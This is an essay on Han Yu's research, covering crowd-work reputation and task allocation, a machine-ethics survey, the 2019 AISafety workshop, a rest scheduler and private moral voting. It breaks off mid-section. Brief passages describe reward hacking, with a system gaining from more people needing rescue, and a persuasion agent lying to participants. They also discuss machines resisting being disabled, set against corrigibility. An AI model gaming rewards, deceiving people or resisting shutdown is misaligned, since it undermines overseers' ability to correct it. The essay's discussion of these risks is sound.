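# Han Yu on building ethics into AI and early AI safety workshops

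## Trust between agents and the management of crowd work, up to 2017

Han Yu is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Yu led a 2018 survey of methods for making AI systems take moral considerations into account, and in 2019 helped organize the first AISafety workshop at IJCAI, one of the main AI research conferences. Most of Yu's current research concerns federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without moving their data. Yu's career combines three aims that are easy to confuse: making AI decide ethically, treating the people in an AI system fairly, and keeping AI safe. The research up to 2017 mostly concerns the fair treatment of people, although Yu and co-authors usually described it as a matter of efficiency.

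Yu earned a degree in computer engineering at NTU in 2007 and worked as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in Singapore until 2008. Yu then returned to NTU and finished a doctorate in 2014 with the thesis *Situation-aware trust management in multi-agent systems*. From 2015 to 2018 Yu held a Lee Kuan Yew postdoctoral fellowship at a centre for research on ageing that NTU ran with the University of British Columbia, and spent 2017–2018 as a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yu was a Nanyang Assistant Professor at NTU from 2018 to 2024 and is now a tenured associate professor there.

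### How an agent decides whom to rely on

In this field, an agent is a program or person that acts on its own towards goals, and a multi-agent system contains several agents. Online marketplaces are multi-agent systems, and so are crowdsourcing sites, which divide work into tasks for many people. Agents there often have to rely on strangers whose work they cannot inspect beforehand. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the usual remedy, in which parties rate each other after a transaction and others use the pooled ratings to decide whether to deal with them. The ratings also give the parties a reason to behave well.

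Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, split the decision into two steps. The agent estimates how well each candidate is likely to perform, and then it picks one. Trust is the estimate an agent forms from its own experience; reputation pools the experience of many agents. One of the earliest and most common ways to turn experience into a number, the Beta Reputation System of 2002, starts from two counts:

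score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer with no record scores 1/2. But two successes in two attempts also give 0.75, so the score alone is not enough to tell how much evidence it is based on. Wang and Singh, whose work the survey covers, therefore computed a separate certainty value, which rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the evidence conflicts.

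Agents with little experience of their own need other agents' reports. Many models give the two sources equal weight. Mui and Mohtashemi instead proposed that an agent start by relying wholly on reports and shift to its own observations as their number approaches a minimum of −ln((1 − ϑ)/2) / (2ε²), where ε is the acceptable error and ϑ the required confidence. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the minimum is about 185 dealings with the same partner, who could cheat the agent well before then.

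Reports can also be dishonest. On Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, some sellers inflated their ratings through sham transactions, and did so more slowly once buyers learned to distrust scores that rose too fast. One defence, by Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska, combines all the reports with equal weight into a majority opinion and tests each report against it. The filter discards any report that falls in the extreme tails, recomputes the majority opinion and continues testing. It works only while most raters are honest, because a dishonest majority would make it discard the honest reports. An agent can avoid this problem by judging reports against its own experience, but an agent with enough experience to do that hardly needs the reports.

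### When a good reputation does harm

For the second step, picking a partner, Yu and colleagues found a consensus in the literature that a client should choose the candidate with the highest reputation. This is sensible for each client separately, but it assumes that a provider can serve any number of requests at once without getting worse. That assumption, which went unexamined in most models, is nearly true of a file server but not of a person transcribing audio.

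The survey includes a simulation of what happens without the assumption. It had 1,000 clients and 200 providers. Half the providers produced correct work 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Each provider could serve ten requests per time step, and clients counted anything later than three steps as a failure. Clients chose the best-rated provider they knew 85% of the time and a random one 15% of the time. The reliable providers earned good reputations, attracted too many requests, missed deadlines and lost their reputations. Demand then fell, and the cycle began again. Their scores averaged 0.53, about 41% below their true reliability of 0.9. When providers dropped expired requests and told the clients so, the average fell to 0.43 because the complaints arrived sooner.

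The hundred reliable providers in this simulation could together serve 1,000 requests per step, exactly as many as the clients made. The damage came from requests bunching together, which also made the scores unfair because a provider's rating now depended on what other clients had chosen to do. Yu's group called this the reputation damage problem. They first proposed a central broker to spread tasks among the reputable providers, but it scaled poorly and clients could not see how it made decisions. A further paper, Yu, Miao and colleagues' *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, replaced the broker with a method that helps each provider decide which requests to accept.

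### Backlogs and Lyapunov optimization

The remedies that followed share a piece of mathematics that Yu has gone on using ever since. Each worker has a backlog q, which changes from one time step to the next according to

q(t+1) = max[0, q(t) + new tasks − finished tasks]

A worker who has six tasks waiting, receives five more and finishes four ends up with a backlog of seven. The congestion score for the whole system is half the sum of the squares of all the workers' backlogs. Two workers with backlogs of 10 and 0 score 50, while two with backlogs of 5 each score 25, though the same ten tasks are waiting. Because the backlogs are squared, giving a worker another task raises the score by roughly the backlog that worker already has. It rises by 10.5 if the worker has ten tasks waiting and by 0.5 if the worker has none.

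Lyapunov optimization, a technique from the engineering of communication networks, turns this into a decision rule. At every step, the system weighs the expected rise in congestion against another objective, such as income or the quality of results, and picks the action with the best balance. The rule needs no forecast of demand. A single weight sets the trade-off between congestion and the other objective, and one can prove bounds on both.

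Yu, Miao and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation-aware Task Allocation for Human Trustees*, applied the technique to people. They pointed to reports of Taobao sellers who were chronically overworked, some of whom had died of exhaustion, and objected that existing models treated a person's welfare as proportional to income. In their model well-being is ln(1 + income), so each extra dollar counts for less. A worker's software assistant then accepts new tasks up to

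Ψ/q − 1/(rR)

rounded down, and never beyond the worker's capacity. Ψ is the worker's declared eagerness to work, r the worker's reputation and R the pay per task. With Ψ at 60, r at 0.8 and R at 5, someone with ten tasks waiting accepts five more, and someone with twenty accepts two. For a more realistic test the group recorded how 122 students in China, in 20 teams, divided up 733 software tasks over eight weeks, and modelled simulated agents on what they saw. The formula does protect workers from a pile-up. It contains no term for tiredness, though; effort counts only in so far as work is left waiting.

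### Herding in networks of workers

In *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2016) studied how requests pile up on a small group of reputable workers while others sit idle, which they call herding. They looked at networks in which people know only their own contacts and can pass tasks on to them. The paper extends *Efficient Task Subdelegation for Crowdsourcing* (2015), which dealt with passing tasks on at fixed prices, by letting workers set their own prices.

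In this scheme, a software assistant makes three decisions for each worker. It passes work on when the worker's backlog, plus a second notional queue that grows while tasks sit unfinished, exceeds the worker's eagerness multiplied by the average price that trusted contacts charge. The contact who takes a task must have a good enough reputation and must not charge more than the worker earns for it. The assistant sets the worker's price at p = q/(2ρr), where ρ is eagerness, or at a fixed minimum if that is higher. It accepts new work only if prρ is greater than q.

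The pricing rule that Yu and colleagues derived is flawed. Apart from a positive factor, the quantity they wanted to maximize is rρp² − qp. They set its derivative to zero, but the curve opens upward, so the price they found is its lowest point. It has this shape because their demand formula, drawn from research on eBay and Taobao sellers, makes orders rise in proportion to price. (They note that other demand formulas could replace it.) At p = q/(2ρr), prρ equals q/2, which is never greater than q, so a worker who has raised the price above the minimum accepts no work and earns no income. The higher price can still warn others that the worker is busy.

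The scheme still performed well in simulation. The researchers built a network of 10,476 artificial workers from Epinions, a dataset of trust and distrust between users, and varied the workload from 5% to 100% of what the workers could handle. They compared their scheme with four others: equal shares, allocation by reputation, reputation discounted by workload, and their own 2013 method for choosing which requests to accept. Under the new scheme, fewer than 7% of tasks came back wrong, about the same as with workload-discounted reputation, and far fewer tasks missed their deadlines than under any of the other schemes. Workers also earned at least 14.9% more on average than under the 2013 method, which was the best of the four. None of the four allowed workers to pass tasks on, so the comparison supports sub-delegation in general but provides little evidence for these particular formulas.

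### An algorithm against human managers

In the 2016 scheme every worker had an assistant. A year later the group put the same mathematics in the manager's chair. Algorithmic management, as the 2026 review *The algorithmic management paradox* defines it, means using software for managerial functions such as allocating tasks, monitoring people and evaluating their performance. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Management for Improving Collective Productivity in Crowdsourcing*, concentrated on allocation. Their algorithm ranks workers by a "worker desirability index":

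index = σ × reputation − backlog

It goes down the list, giving each worker tasks up to a limit, and stops when the tasks run out or no remaining worker has an index above zero. Any leftover tasks wait. Suppose one worker has a reputation of 0.9 and 15 tasks waiting, and another has a reputation of 0.7 and 4 tasks waiting. With σ at 20, their indexes are 3 and 10, so the less reputable worker comes first. With σ at 100, they are 75 and 66, so the more reputable worker does. A high σ improves quality but increases delay, and the paper's proofs reflect this trade-off. As σ grows, the gap to an all-knowing allocator shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, while the bound on backlogs grows in proportion to σ.

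In a simulation with 1,000 artificial workers, the algorithm completed 90.4% of tasks correctly and on time, averaged over all settings. Its success rate was 10.2% higher than that of the best of four alternatives, a mix of reputation and load balancing.

Between 2014 and 2016, 1,144 participants in Singapore and China played *Agile Manager*, an online game in which they assigned tasks to ten virtual workers without knowing for certain how reliable or fast each one was. *A dataset of human decision-making in teamwork management* likens the situation to running a software project. In every session, the algorithm managed an identical team under the same uncertainty. The game's six levels combined three workloads with two kinds of team, one in which the reliable workers were also fast and one in which they were slow.

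Over 9,043 sessions, the algorithm beat the player 68% of the time, and 83% of the time at medium workload. Under overload, the players won more often than they lost, but average scores were about equal because the algorithm won by larger margins. Players who combined reputation with load balancing, roughly the algorithm's own approach, outperformed it from the fourth level on. One of them described spending the first days of a game finding out who was incompetent and who was merely slow, then adjusting, whereas the index has no phase of deliberate probing.

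How much this matters depends on how busy real platforms are, and the two papers differ on that. Yu and colleagues treat the 83% as the relevant figure because, they write, workloads on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk are often medium. The previous year's herding paper recommended its own method on the grounds that high workloads are common in crowdsourcing. If the herding paper is right, the algorithm's advantage over a thoughtful human manager is much smaller than the 83% figure suggests.

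### What the method assumes about workers

In the 2017 experiment, people acted only as managers, and the workers were software that could not refuse or resent a task. The proofs likewise hold only if workers follow the recommendations, and the paper leaves the effect of non-compliance to future research. The model also requires a number for each worker's motivation, which a platform can ask for or infer from past output. Inferring it is risky because someone who is ill or worn out produces less and may look unmotivated. Setting the number to zero lets a worker stop receiving tasks, which is a safeguard if the worker controls the number. In the simulations, the researchers gave every worker the same value and used it to trade quality against speed.

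The 2013 survey had called for allocating tasks in a way that gives workers a balance between work and life. The 2017 paper names the platform's revenue as the business objective, and sets aside approaches that minimize individual regret because they would interfere with it. It maximizes "social welfare" instead, but its formulas define this as the expected number of successful tasks. The objective no longer includes the logarithm of income used in 2014, and smoother workloads are the only part of it that a worker would notice. Research on gig workers suggests that this leaves out a lot. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing*, from 2026, describes some gains in efficiency and autonomy, but also a faster pace and a sense of alienation as people keep adjusting to targets set by an algorithm. After 2017, Yu returned to workers' interests with research on scheduling rest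 as well as work.

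## The survey of machine ethics and the AI safety workshop, 2018–2019

In July 2018 Yu turned from how algorithms treat workers to how AI systems should make moral decisions. In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) surveyed machine ethics, the research on making AI systems consider morality when they make decisions. According to the overview *Machine Ethics*, this branch of AI ethics is far smaller than the one concerned with how the people who build and operate AI should behave.

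Earlier surveys had focused on psychology, society and law. The latest survey of technical methods dated from 2006 and covered only agents that decide alone. Yu and colleagues wanted to show AI researchers what their field had built since then. They drew mainly on four AI conferences and sorted 20 papers into four areas: tools for exploring ethical dilemmas, methods for a single agent's decisions, methods for a group's decisions, and ethics in systems that try to influence people. They defined an ethical dilemma as a situation in which every available choice breaks some accepted ethical principle and the agent still has to choose.

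Han Yu and his co-authors took their account of ethics from Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier. Consequentialist ethics requires an agent to compare the outcomes of its options and pick the option with the morally best outcome. Deontological ethics requires it to respect the obligations, duties and rights that apply in the situation, and virtue ethics requires it to act and think according to moral values such as bravery and justice.

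Two of the explanations Yu and colleagues add are doubtful. They write that agents with deontological ethics follow established social norms, and that virtuous agents should have an inner drive to be perceived favourably by others. But duty can require someone to break a norm, such as by reporting a fraud that the whole office tolerates, and wanting to be seen as good is different from being good. These explanations matter because several methods in the survey also use what people commonly do or approve of to determine what is right.

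### Exploring dilemmas: GenEth and the Moral Machine

GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, helps ethicists work out principles for a particular field. The ethicists list the relevant features, such as harm and benefit, and give them whole-number values. A duty is a responsibility to minimize or maximize one of these features. Each action is represented by a row of numbers that show how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and each case compares two actions. The program infers a general principle from the ethicists' verdicts on the cases, using inductive logic programming, which searches for rules consistent with a set of examples.

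Suppose a care robot can either remind a patient again to take a medicine or leave the patient alone, and each option is scored on preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, in that order. For a vital drug, reminding scores (2, −1) and leaving the patient alone scores (−2, 1), so reminding is 4 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. For a vitamin pill, the scores are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so reminding is only 2 points better on harm and still 2 points worse on autonomy. If the ethicists favour reminding in the first case but not in the second, one possible principle is to remind again when doing so is at least 3 points better on harm. A threshold of 4 fits equally well, so the ethicists need to judge a case in between. The method makes their reasoning explicit and consistent, but they still have to supply the scores and the verdicts.

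Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put such questions to the public through a website, the Moral Machine. Visitors see a self-driving car that has malfunctioned and will harm someone whatever it does, and they choose the outcome they prefer. The researchers analyse the answers for eight considerations, including saving more lives, protecting passengers, upholding the law, and preferences about age, gender and social value. Visitors can also design their own dilemmas.

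Yu and colleagues report that the project had feedback from 3 million participants, who generally preferred the car to sacrifice someone if this saved more lives. But when that person was the car's own passenger, more people wanted this feature in others' cars than in their own. Yu and colleagues also mention proposals to avoid the choice, by letting the car decide at random or by keeping self-driving cars away from human traffic.

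The survey also warns that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, so it is unclear how far the answers reflect actual choices. The warning is sensible, but the source cited for it, a 2014 paper by Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan, is weak support. That paper is about whether people have insight into their own abilities, not whether they would act on their moral opinions.

### Ethics shaping and its main assumption

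The largest of the four areas, with eight papers, covers how a single agent makes decisions. Some of these methods rely on explicit rules. MoralDM, for example, applies "protected values", which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, and compares a new situation with similar ones already resolved. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin proposed ethics shaping in 2018 so that developers would not have to write such rules.

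Wu and Lin's method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They add a second reward to the one for the task. This second reward is positive for ethical decisions, negative for unethical ones and zero when ethics is not involved. The system learns it from records of human behaviour in the same field, on the assumption that most of what people do is ethical.

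Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute it takes, and a shortcut through a hospital ward would save four minutes. People almost always walk around the ward, so the ethics reward deducts six points for going through it. The robot learns to go around, but it would take the shortcut if doing so saved seven minutes. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed deduction, so a deduction is weaker than a protected value, which prohibits the act outright.

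The assumption about human behaviour is good enough for many purposes. Nearly all drivers brake for a pedestrian, and a car that learned from them would do the right thing without anyone having to write a rule. The assumption fails where common practice is wrong. On a road where most drivers speed, the records would make speeding look ethical. The filter for dishonest ratings described earlier has a similar limitation, since it works only while most raters are honest. But a buyer can later find out whether the seller delivered, whereas there is no comparable check on whether the majority behaved morally.

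The survey itself contains a further reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues explain that self-driving cars raise a new ethical question because their designers can decide in advance what the car should do in an accident. A careful human driver, they say, has little time to decide and acts on instinct, and so is hard to blame. If they are right, records of what drivers do in accidents mostly show reflexes. A car that learned its ethics from those records would copy behaviour that Yu and colleagues excuse in people because they had no time to choose it.

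Researchers also have to choose between opinions, which the Moral Machine collects, and conduct, which ethics shaping uses. If these differ as much as Yu and colleagues say, they will produce different machines. In the survey, Yu and colleagues recommend studying people in different social and cultural settings to complement the crowdsourced opinions, and hope this will help researchers derive coherent goals from apparently inconsistent judgements. They do not say which kind of evidence should take priority when people approve of one thing and do another.

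### Norms for groups, and machines that persuade

The survey describes Munindar Singh's framework for groups of people and software agents, which needs no central authority. Members make their own decisions but take on roles, each with required qualifications, privileges and penalties for misbehaviour. The group writes its norms in a standard form that covers commitments, authorizations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. Members track each other's reputations to know whom to trust.

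This is a new use for reputation models, but it has the same problems as earlier uses. In the 2013 simulation described earlier, reliable providers lost their good reputations because they received too many requests. In a society that enforced its norms this way, an overworked member could look like one that breaks its commitments. Yu's group had spent years on this problem, but the survey does not connect it with Singh's proposal. The survey does cover how groups can change their rules as circumstances change and how they can combine members' moral preferences, for example by voting.

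For systems that try to influence people, Yu and colleagues start from the Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of ethical principles for behavioural research. Under its principles, such systems must preserve people's autonomy, their benefits must outweigh their risks, and both must be distributed fairly among different groups. Their main example is a study by Oliviero Stock, Marco Guerini and Fabio Pianesi of whether a machine can persuade someone to do harm for a good end. Participants faced a version of the trolley problem in which they could save five people by pushing a bystander onto the track. Either a person playing the station master or a persuasion agent appealed to their emotions, gave them utilitarian arguments or lied to them.

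Participants had a strongly negative attitude to the persuasion agent from the start. Arguments and lies both worked better than emotional appeals, and the results did not differ significantly by gender or culture. The survey concludes that designers should take a person's character, ethical attitude and expertise into account when choosing a persuasion strategy. That may make persuasion more effective, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of autonomy, and a system that can tailor its lies to each person is more dangerous than one that treats everybody alike.

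In the same part of the survey, Yu and colleagues cite three of their own crowdsourcing papers as examples of algorithms whose objectives include human-centric values. The algorithm in one of these, the 2017 paper on algorithmic management, maximizes successful tasks and makes no moral judgements, so citing it here blurs the distinction between making AI decide ethically and treating people fairly.

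The four areas classify methods mainly by who is deciding and for what purpose. An older scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, which AIhub summarizes, classifies them by where the ethics comes from. Top-down methods build in an ethical theory, bottom-up methods learn from examples or from the environment, and hybrid methods combine the two. The older scheme suits current systems better. A large language model chatbot can judge the conduct of others, act by itself and influence its users, so it falls into several of the survey's areas at once, while its developers still have to decide how far to rely on written principles and how far on examples. Because language models accept descriptions in ordinary language, they have also eased a problem that the survey treats as central for machine learning, how to represent a dilemma in a general form, but whose judgements they should learn is as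 unsettled as it was in 2018.

### Views on artificial general intelligence and regulation

The survey opens with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and eventually exceeds human capabilities. Yu and colleagues write that many people see a self-aware AGI as a threat to human existence, that such public anxiety tends to be an overreaction, and that AGI is "still decades away". They cite a 2011 paper on why people perceive machines as moral agents to support the claim of overreaction, but give no source or argument for the forecast.

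"Decades" from 2018 means 2038 at the earliest. At the end of 2026, AI matches or outperforms specialists in a good deal of intellectual work, including mathematics and programming. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, but the forecast now looks much too confident. Self-awareness is also a poor test of danger, since a system can pursue a badly chosen goal without it.

The authors argued that because AGI was far off, attention should go to existing systems. They called for a unified global regulatory framework "as soon as possible", naming autonomous vehicles, autonomous weapons and cryptocurrencies. No such framework exists eight years later. They also wanted research on who is responsible when AI causes harm, and more ethics training for AI engineers, who tend to be more familiar with weighing outcomes than with duties and virtues.

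Yu and colleagues' last research question is what happens when people learn that a machine is ethical and take advantage of it. They imagine a child spraying paint over the sensors of an autonomous gun that will not harm non-combatants. The child is a non-combatant and a can of paint is not a lethal weapon, so the gun's rules do not let it respond, and the paint leaves it useless. They suggest using adversarial game theory, a way of finding the best strategy against an opponent who anticipates it, so that the machine can still achieve its design objectives.

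The problem is real, because people can exploit any predictable restraint. But the proposed remedy assumes that the gun's objectives are worth preserving. One could equally say that a weapon that lets a child disable it has behaved correctly, and that its owners should have fenced it off. Planning against such exploitation is harmless if it leads to better-protected sensors, but not if it leads the machine to make exceptions to its rule about children.

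These are the joint views of six authors, and Yu's later public statements add little about AGI. *Han Yu's Homepage* lists a talk on ethical AI at the 2018 IJCAI conference and one on the ethics of AI for the Asian Productivity Organization in March 2021. Between the two talks, Yu wrote a magazine article for the Singapore Computer Society titled "Ethics and AI: Teaching Our Machines to Tell Right from Wrong", according to Nanyang Technological University's *Dr Han Yu's Article for SCS, The IT Society* (2019). In a later interview, AI Singapore's *AI Models that Protect your Privacy*, Yu spoke about making federated learning fair, interpretable and robust as well as private. Yu's only complaint there about large models such as ChatGPT was that they are too complex for anyone to tell which of their knowledge is useful for a given task. The interview doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and a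 few sentences from 2018 are thin evidence of what Yu thinks about it today.

### The AISafety workshop in Macao

A year after the survey, Yu helped organize the AISafety 2019 workshop, held in Macao on August 11–12 as part of the IJCAI conference. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*, the workshop had eight organizers, and its sponsors included a University of Cambridge institute.

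According to the call for papers, EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that fail for machines that learn and act with growing autonomy. The workshop sought work on present-day systems and on more capable future ones, including AGI. Its topics included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend; corrigibility, or whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that do more than people can check.

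The 2018 survey covers none of these topics, though they bear on its examples. Ethics shaping rewards a system for ethical decisions, but a system that earns points for rescuing people gains when more people need rescue. Exploiting this would be reward hacking. In the survey's example of the spray-painted gun, the person who disables the machine is an adversary, whereas research on corrigibility aims to ensure that people can disable a machine. These views are compatible only if the machine can tell who is entitled to stop it, a question the survey does not raise.

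The first day was for general topics. The workshop had 13 papers in four sessions and seven posters, according to the list in the computer science bibliography dblp, *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. The sessions were on safe learning, the safety of reinforcement learning, autonomous vehicles, and value alignment, ethics and bias. In the reinforcement learning session, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues presented a way to penalize an agent for side effects, and Tom Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to compare proposals for making AGI safe. The workshop also covered machine ethics. Holly Wilson and Andreas Theodorou studied how people perceive moral decisions in driving dilemmas, and Andrea Loreggia and colleagues had a paper on value alignment. The survey includes their earlier method for reconciling an agent's preferences with ethical priorities.

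The second day began a project called the AI Safety Landscape, which was meant to map the field's knowledge and settle its vocabulary. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) describes a first meeting at which participants sought preliminary agreement on the scope of AI safety and its main categories. At a second meeting, in February 2020, participants were still discussing whether to include AGI. Some of AGI's safety problems, such as value alignment, already have counterparts in current systems, but others will not appear until much more powerful systems exist, so they are less immediately relevant to engineers and regulators. Participants also discussed whether ethics should be a separate category.

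Yu was one of eight organizers of the Macao workshop and one of eight editors of its proceedings, but did not write any of the papers. The agenda was not Yu's own either. SafeAI, a sister workshop at the AAAI conference, had issued a call for a January 2019 meeting with nearly the same topics, including all three that the survey leaves out. EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* lists five organizers, not including Yu.

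Yu did not stay with either series. The dblp page *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, which covers 2019 to 2023, lists Yu as an editor only for 2019. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists other people as organizers and reviewers. Yu is also absent from SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* page for 2020, which includes reviewers as well as organizers, and from SafeAI's page for 2021. By December 2019, four months after the Macao workshop, Yu was co-chairing a workshop on federated learning.

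## Ethical guidelines turned into working methods, 2019–2023

The 2018 survey reviewed mostly other people's methods. Over the next five years, Yu helped develop a scheduler that tells crowd workers when to rest, a way to keep votes on moral dilemmas private, and two card games that get engineers to discuss ethics while they design an AI system. Only the voting method is about making AI decide ethically, while the others concern the people AI systems manage or judge.

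### A scheduler that recommends rest

In its Ethically Aligned Design guidelines, the engineers' association IEEE asks designers to give priority to human well-being. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness*, tried to apply these guidelines to crowd work, where most allocation systems leave workers to plan their own breaks. They gave each worker a software assistant that recommends either a number of tasks for the next time slot or a rest. The method is called Computational Productive Laziness, after a rule of thumb that people should work when they are efficient and rest when they are not.

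In every time slot the assistant computes an index:

index = φ − (q + Q) × mood × maximum productivity

Here φ is the weight given to rest, and q is the worker's backlog, as in Yu's earlier models. Mood is a number from 0 to 1, and maximum productivity is the most tasks the worker can finish in one slot. Q is a notional queue that tracks waiting. It grows by the worker's maximum productivity whenever the worker rests with tasks pending, and shrinks by the number of tasks the worker finishes. A negative index means work, and anything else means rest.

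The index comes from Lyapunov optimization, with workers' effort as the quantity to keep low. The method minimizes effort multiplied by the index, so the optimal effort is zero when the index is positive. When the index is negative, the optimal effort is whatever clears the backlog, up to the worker's limit.

Suppose φ is 50 and a worker has a mood of 0.5, a maximum of ten tasks per slot, and four tasks waiting. Q starts at 0, so the index is 50 − 4 × 5 = 30, and the worker rests. Q then rises to 10. If the worker's mood is unchanged and no new tasks have arrived, the index is now 50 − 14 × 5 = −20, so the worker works. Full effort at this mood would finish five tasks, so an effort of 0.8 is enough for the four.

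The rule amounts to a mood threshold that falls while work is waiting. The worker in the example should work if mood exceeds φ divided by (q + Q) × 10. This threshold starts at 1.25, which no mood can reach, and drops to about 0.36 one slot later. A larger φ raises the threshold and so leads to more rest. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, that more emphasis on well-being leads to more effort, but a larger φ means more rest in both the formula and the experiments.

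The index has no term for how long someone has been working. The assistant might therefore never recommend a break to a cheerful worker with a steady supply of tasks, which is a strange gap in a method meant to prevent fatigue.

### How far the simulation supports it

Yu and colleagues tested the scheduler on simulated workers. They based these on 5,547 real profiles of workers' quality and maximum productivity, released by the Chinese company Alibaba. The group's 2017 management algorithm assigned the tasks, which expired if not finished within three time slots. The simulation ran for 10,000 slots at each of 20 workloads.

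The comparison covered five methods. Under the maximum-effort method, workers worked whenever they had tasks. Two methods used fixed thresholds, one for mood alone and one for mood combined with workload. The other two were the new scheduler and a similar mood-based scheduler from 2017 that has no Q.

On average, the new scheduler achieved 89% of the maximum-effort method's completion rate with 69% of the effort. Under the new scheduler, 5.4% of tasks expired, compared with 7.5% under the 2017 scheduler, 29% under the mood threshold and 30% under the combined threshold. Changing φ shifted the balance between work and rest. At one end, workers used 92% of the maximum effort and achieved 99% of the maximum-effort method's completion rate. At the other, with φ at 100, they used 53% of the effort and achieved 78% of the completion rate.

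The figures for the two threshold methods look worse than they need to because they are averages over thresholds from 0.05 to 1, and no sensible operator would choose 1, where nobody works. The 2017 scheduler is a better comparison. Its workers sometimes had too little work for the scheduler to end their rest, but too much for the allocation algorithm to send them more, so they rested until their tasks expired. Adding Q solved this problem but also made people work more. As workloads rose, effort settled at around 60% under the new scheduler and between 20% and 40% under the other three rest-scheduling methods.

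The saving in effort depends heavily on the assumption that output is proportional to mood. In the model, the number of tasks a worker finishes is effort × mood × maximum productivity, rounded down. The same effort therefore produces about three times as much at a mood of 0.9 as at 0.3, so a scheduler can gain simply by moving work to times when workers are in better moods, as long as the tasks don't expire first. Yu and colleagues cite research that happier people are more productive, but proportionality is a much stronger claim. They also describe the result as collective productivity greater than the sum of individual productivity, but the simulated workers don't help each other, so the gain comes from timing.

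The researchers drew a new random mood for each worker in every slot so that no method could benefit from predicting moods. This is reasonable for comparing schedulers, but it means that a worker in a terrible mood could expect an average one a slot later. A real bad mood may last all day, and then waiting for a better one only delays the work. Rest had no effect on mood in the simulation, so the results show how much effort the scheduler saves but not whether its breaks help workers.

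No real workers followed the schedule, but Yu and colleagues planned to try it on a crowdsourcing platform and to explain the recommendations so that users would trust them. The publication list *Han Yu* includes a 2023 follow-up, "FedWM: Federated Crowdsourcing Workforce Management Service for Productive Laziness".

### Who supplies the mood and who sets φ

The scheduler needs each worker's mood in every slot as an input. Yu and colleagues suggest that workers report it through an app, or that software infer it from images of their faces, as some systems do with drivers. They do not discuss privacy or consent. Constantly filming workers' faces could easily harm their well-being more than a few extra breaks would help it.

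Self-reports are less intrusive, but workers can lie. The researchers argue that the 2017 scheduler was vulnerable to false reports and that Q makes the new one more resistant, because waiting tasks eventually outweigh a bad mood. Q does help, but only up to a point. If the worker in the example reported a mood of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the assistant would recommend five slots of rest instead of one, and under the simulation's deadlines the tasks would have expired by then. A worker who always reported zero would never have to work, because the formula multiplies both queues by mood.

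The paper is inconsistent about who controls φ. Yu and colleagues say that the system's operators set it when they describe the method, but treat it as the workers' own wish for rest when they discuss the results. The difference matters because the method guarantees no minimum rest. An operator in a hurry could set φ to 5, and the worker in the example would have to start at once. Yu and colleagues present φ and mood as ways for "stakeholders" to influence the recommendations, but do not say whose wishes prevail when an operator and a worker disagree.

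Using a single φ for everyone would also treat fast and slow workers very differently. A worker who can finish only two tasks per slot, but otherwise matches the one in the example, would rest for 24 slots before the index turned negative.

### Private votes on moral dilemmas

Also in 2019, Yu co-wrote a paper with six others on how people can guide an AI system's moral decisions without revealing their own views. *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a voting method that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2018. That method uses answers from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars, to build a model of society's preferences that can decide new dilemmas.

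The method describes each outcome of a dilemma by a list of numbers, such as how many young passengers or old pedestrians it involves. It then estimates how much weight each voter gives to each item on the list. If a voter's weights are 0.6 for each pedestrian spared and 0.9 for each passenger spared, sparing two pedestrians scores 1.2 and sparing one passenger scores 0.9. The method uses the normal distribution to convert the difference of 0.3 into a 62% probability that this voter would spare the pedestrians. It looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely, then averages all the voters' weights to get the preferences of the society.

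An average can still give people away. Anyone who knows the average and all but one of the voters' weights can calculate the missing ones. Wang and colleagues therefore used differential privacy, a guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one voter's answers. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

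P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Changing one person's answers can make a result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a guarantee.

The amount of noise depends on how far one voter can move the result. Wang and colleagues limit this by capping the sum of the absolute values of each voter's weights at B. Changing a voter's answers can then shift that voter's weights by at most 2B in total, and the average of N voters by at most 2B/N. If the voters trust whoever collects the weights, the collector can add noise of scale 2B/(Nε) to the average; otherwise, each voter has to add noise of scale 2B/ε to their own weights before sending them.

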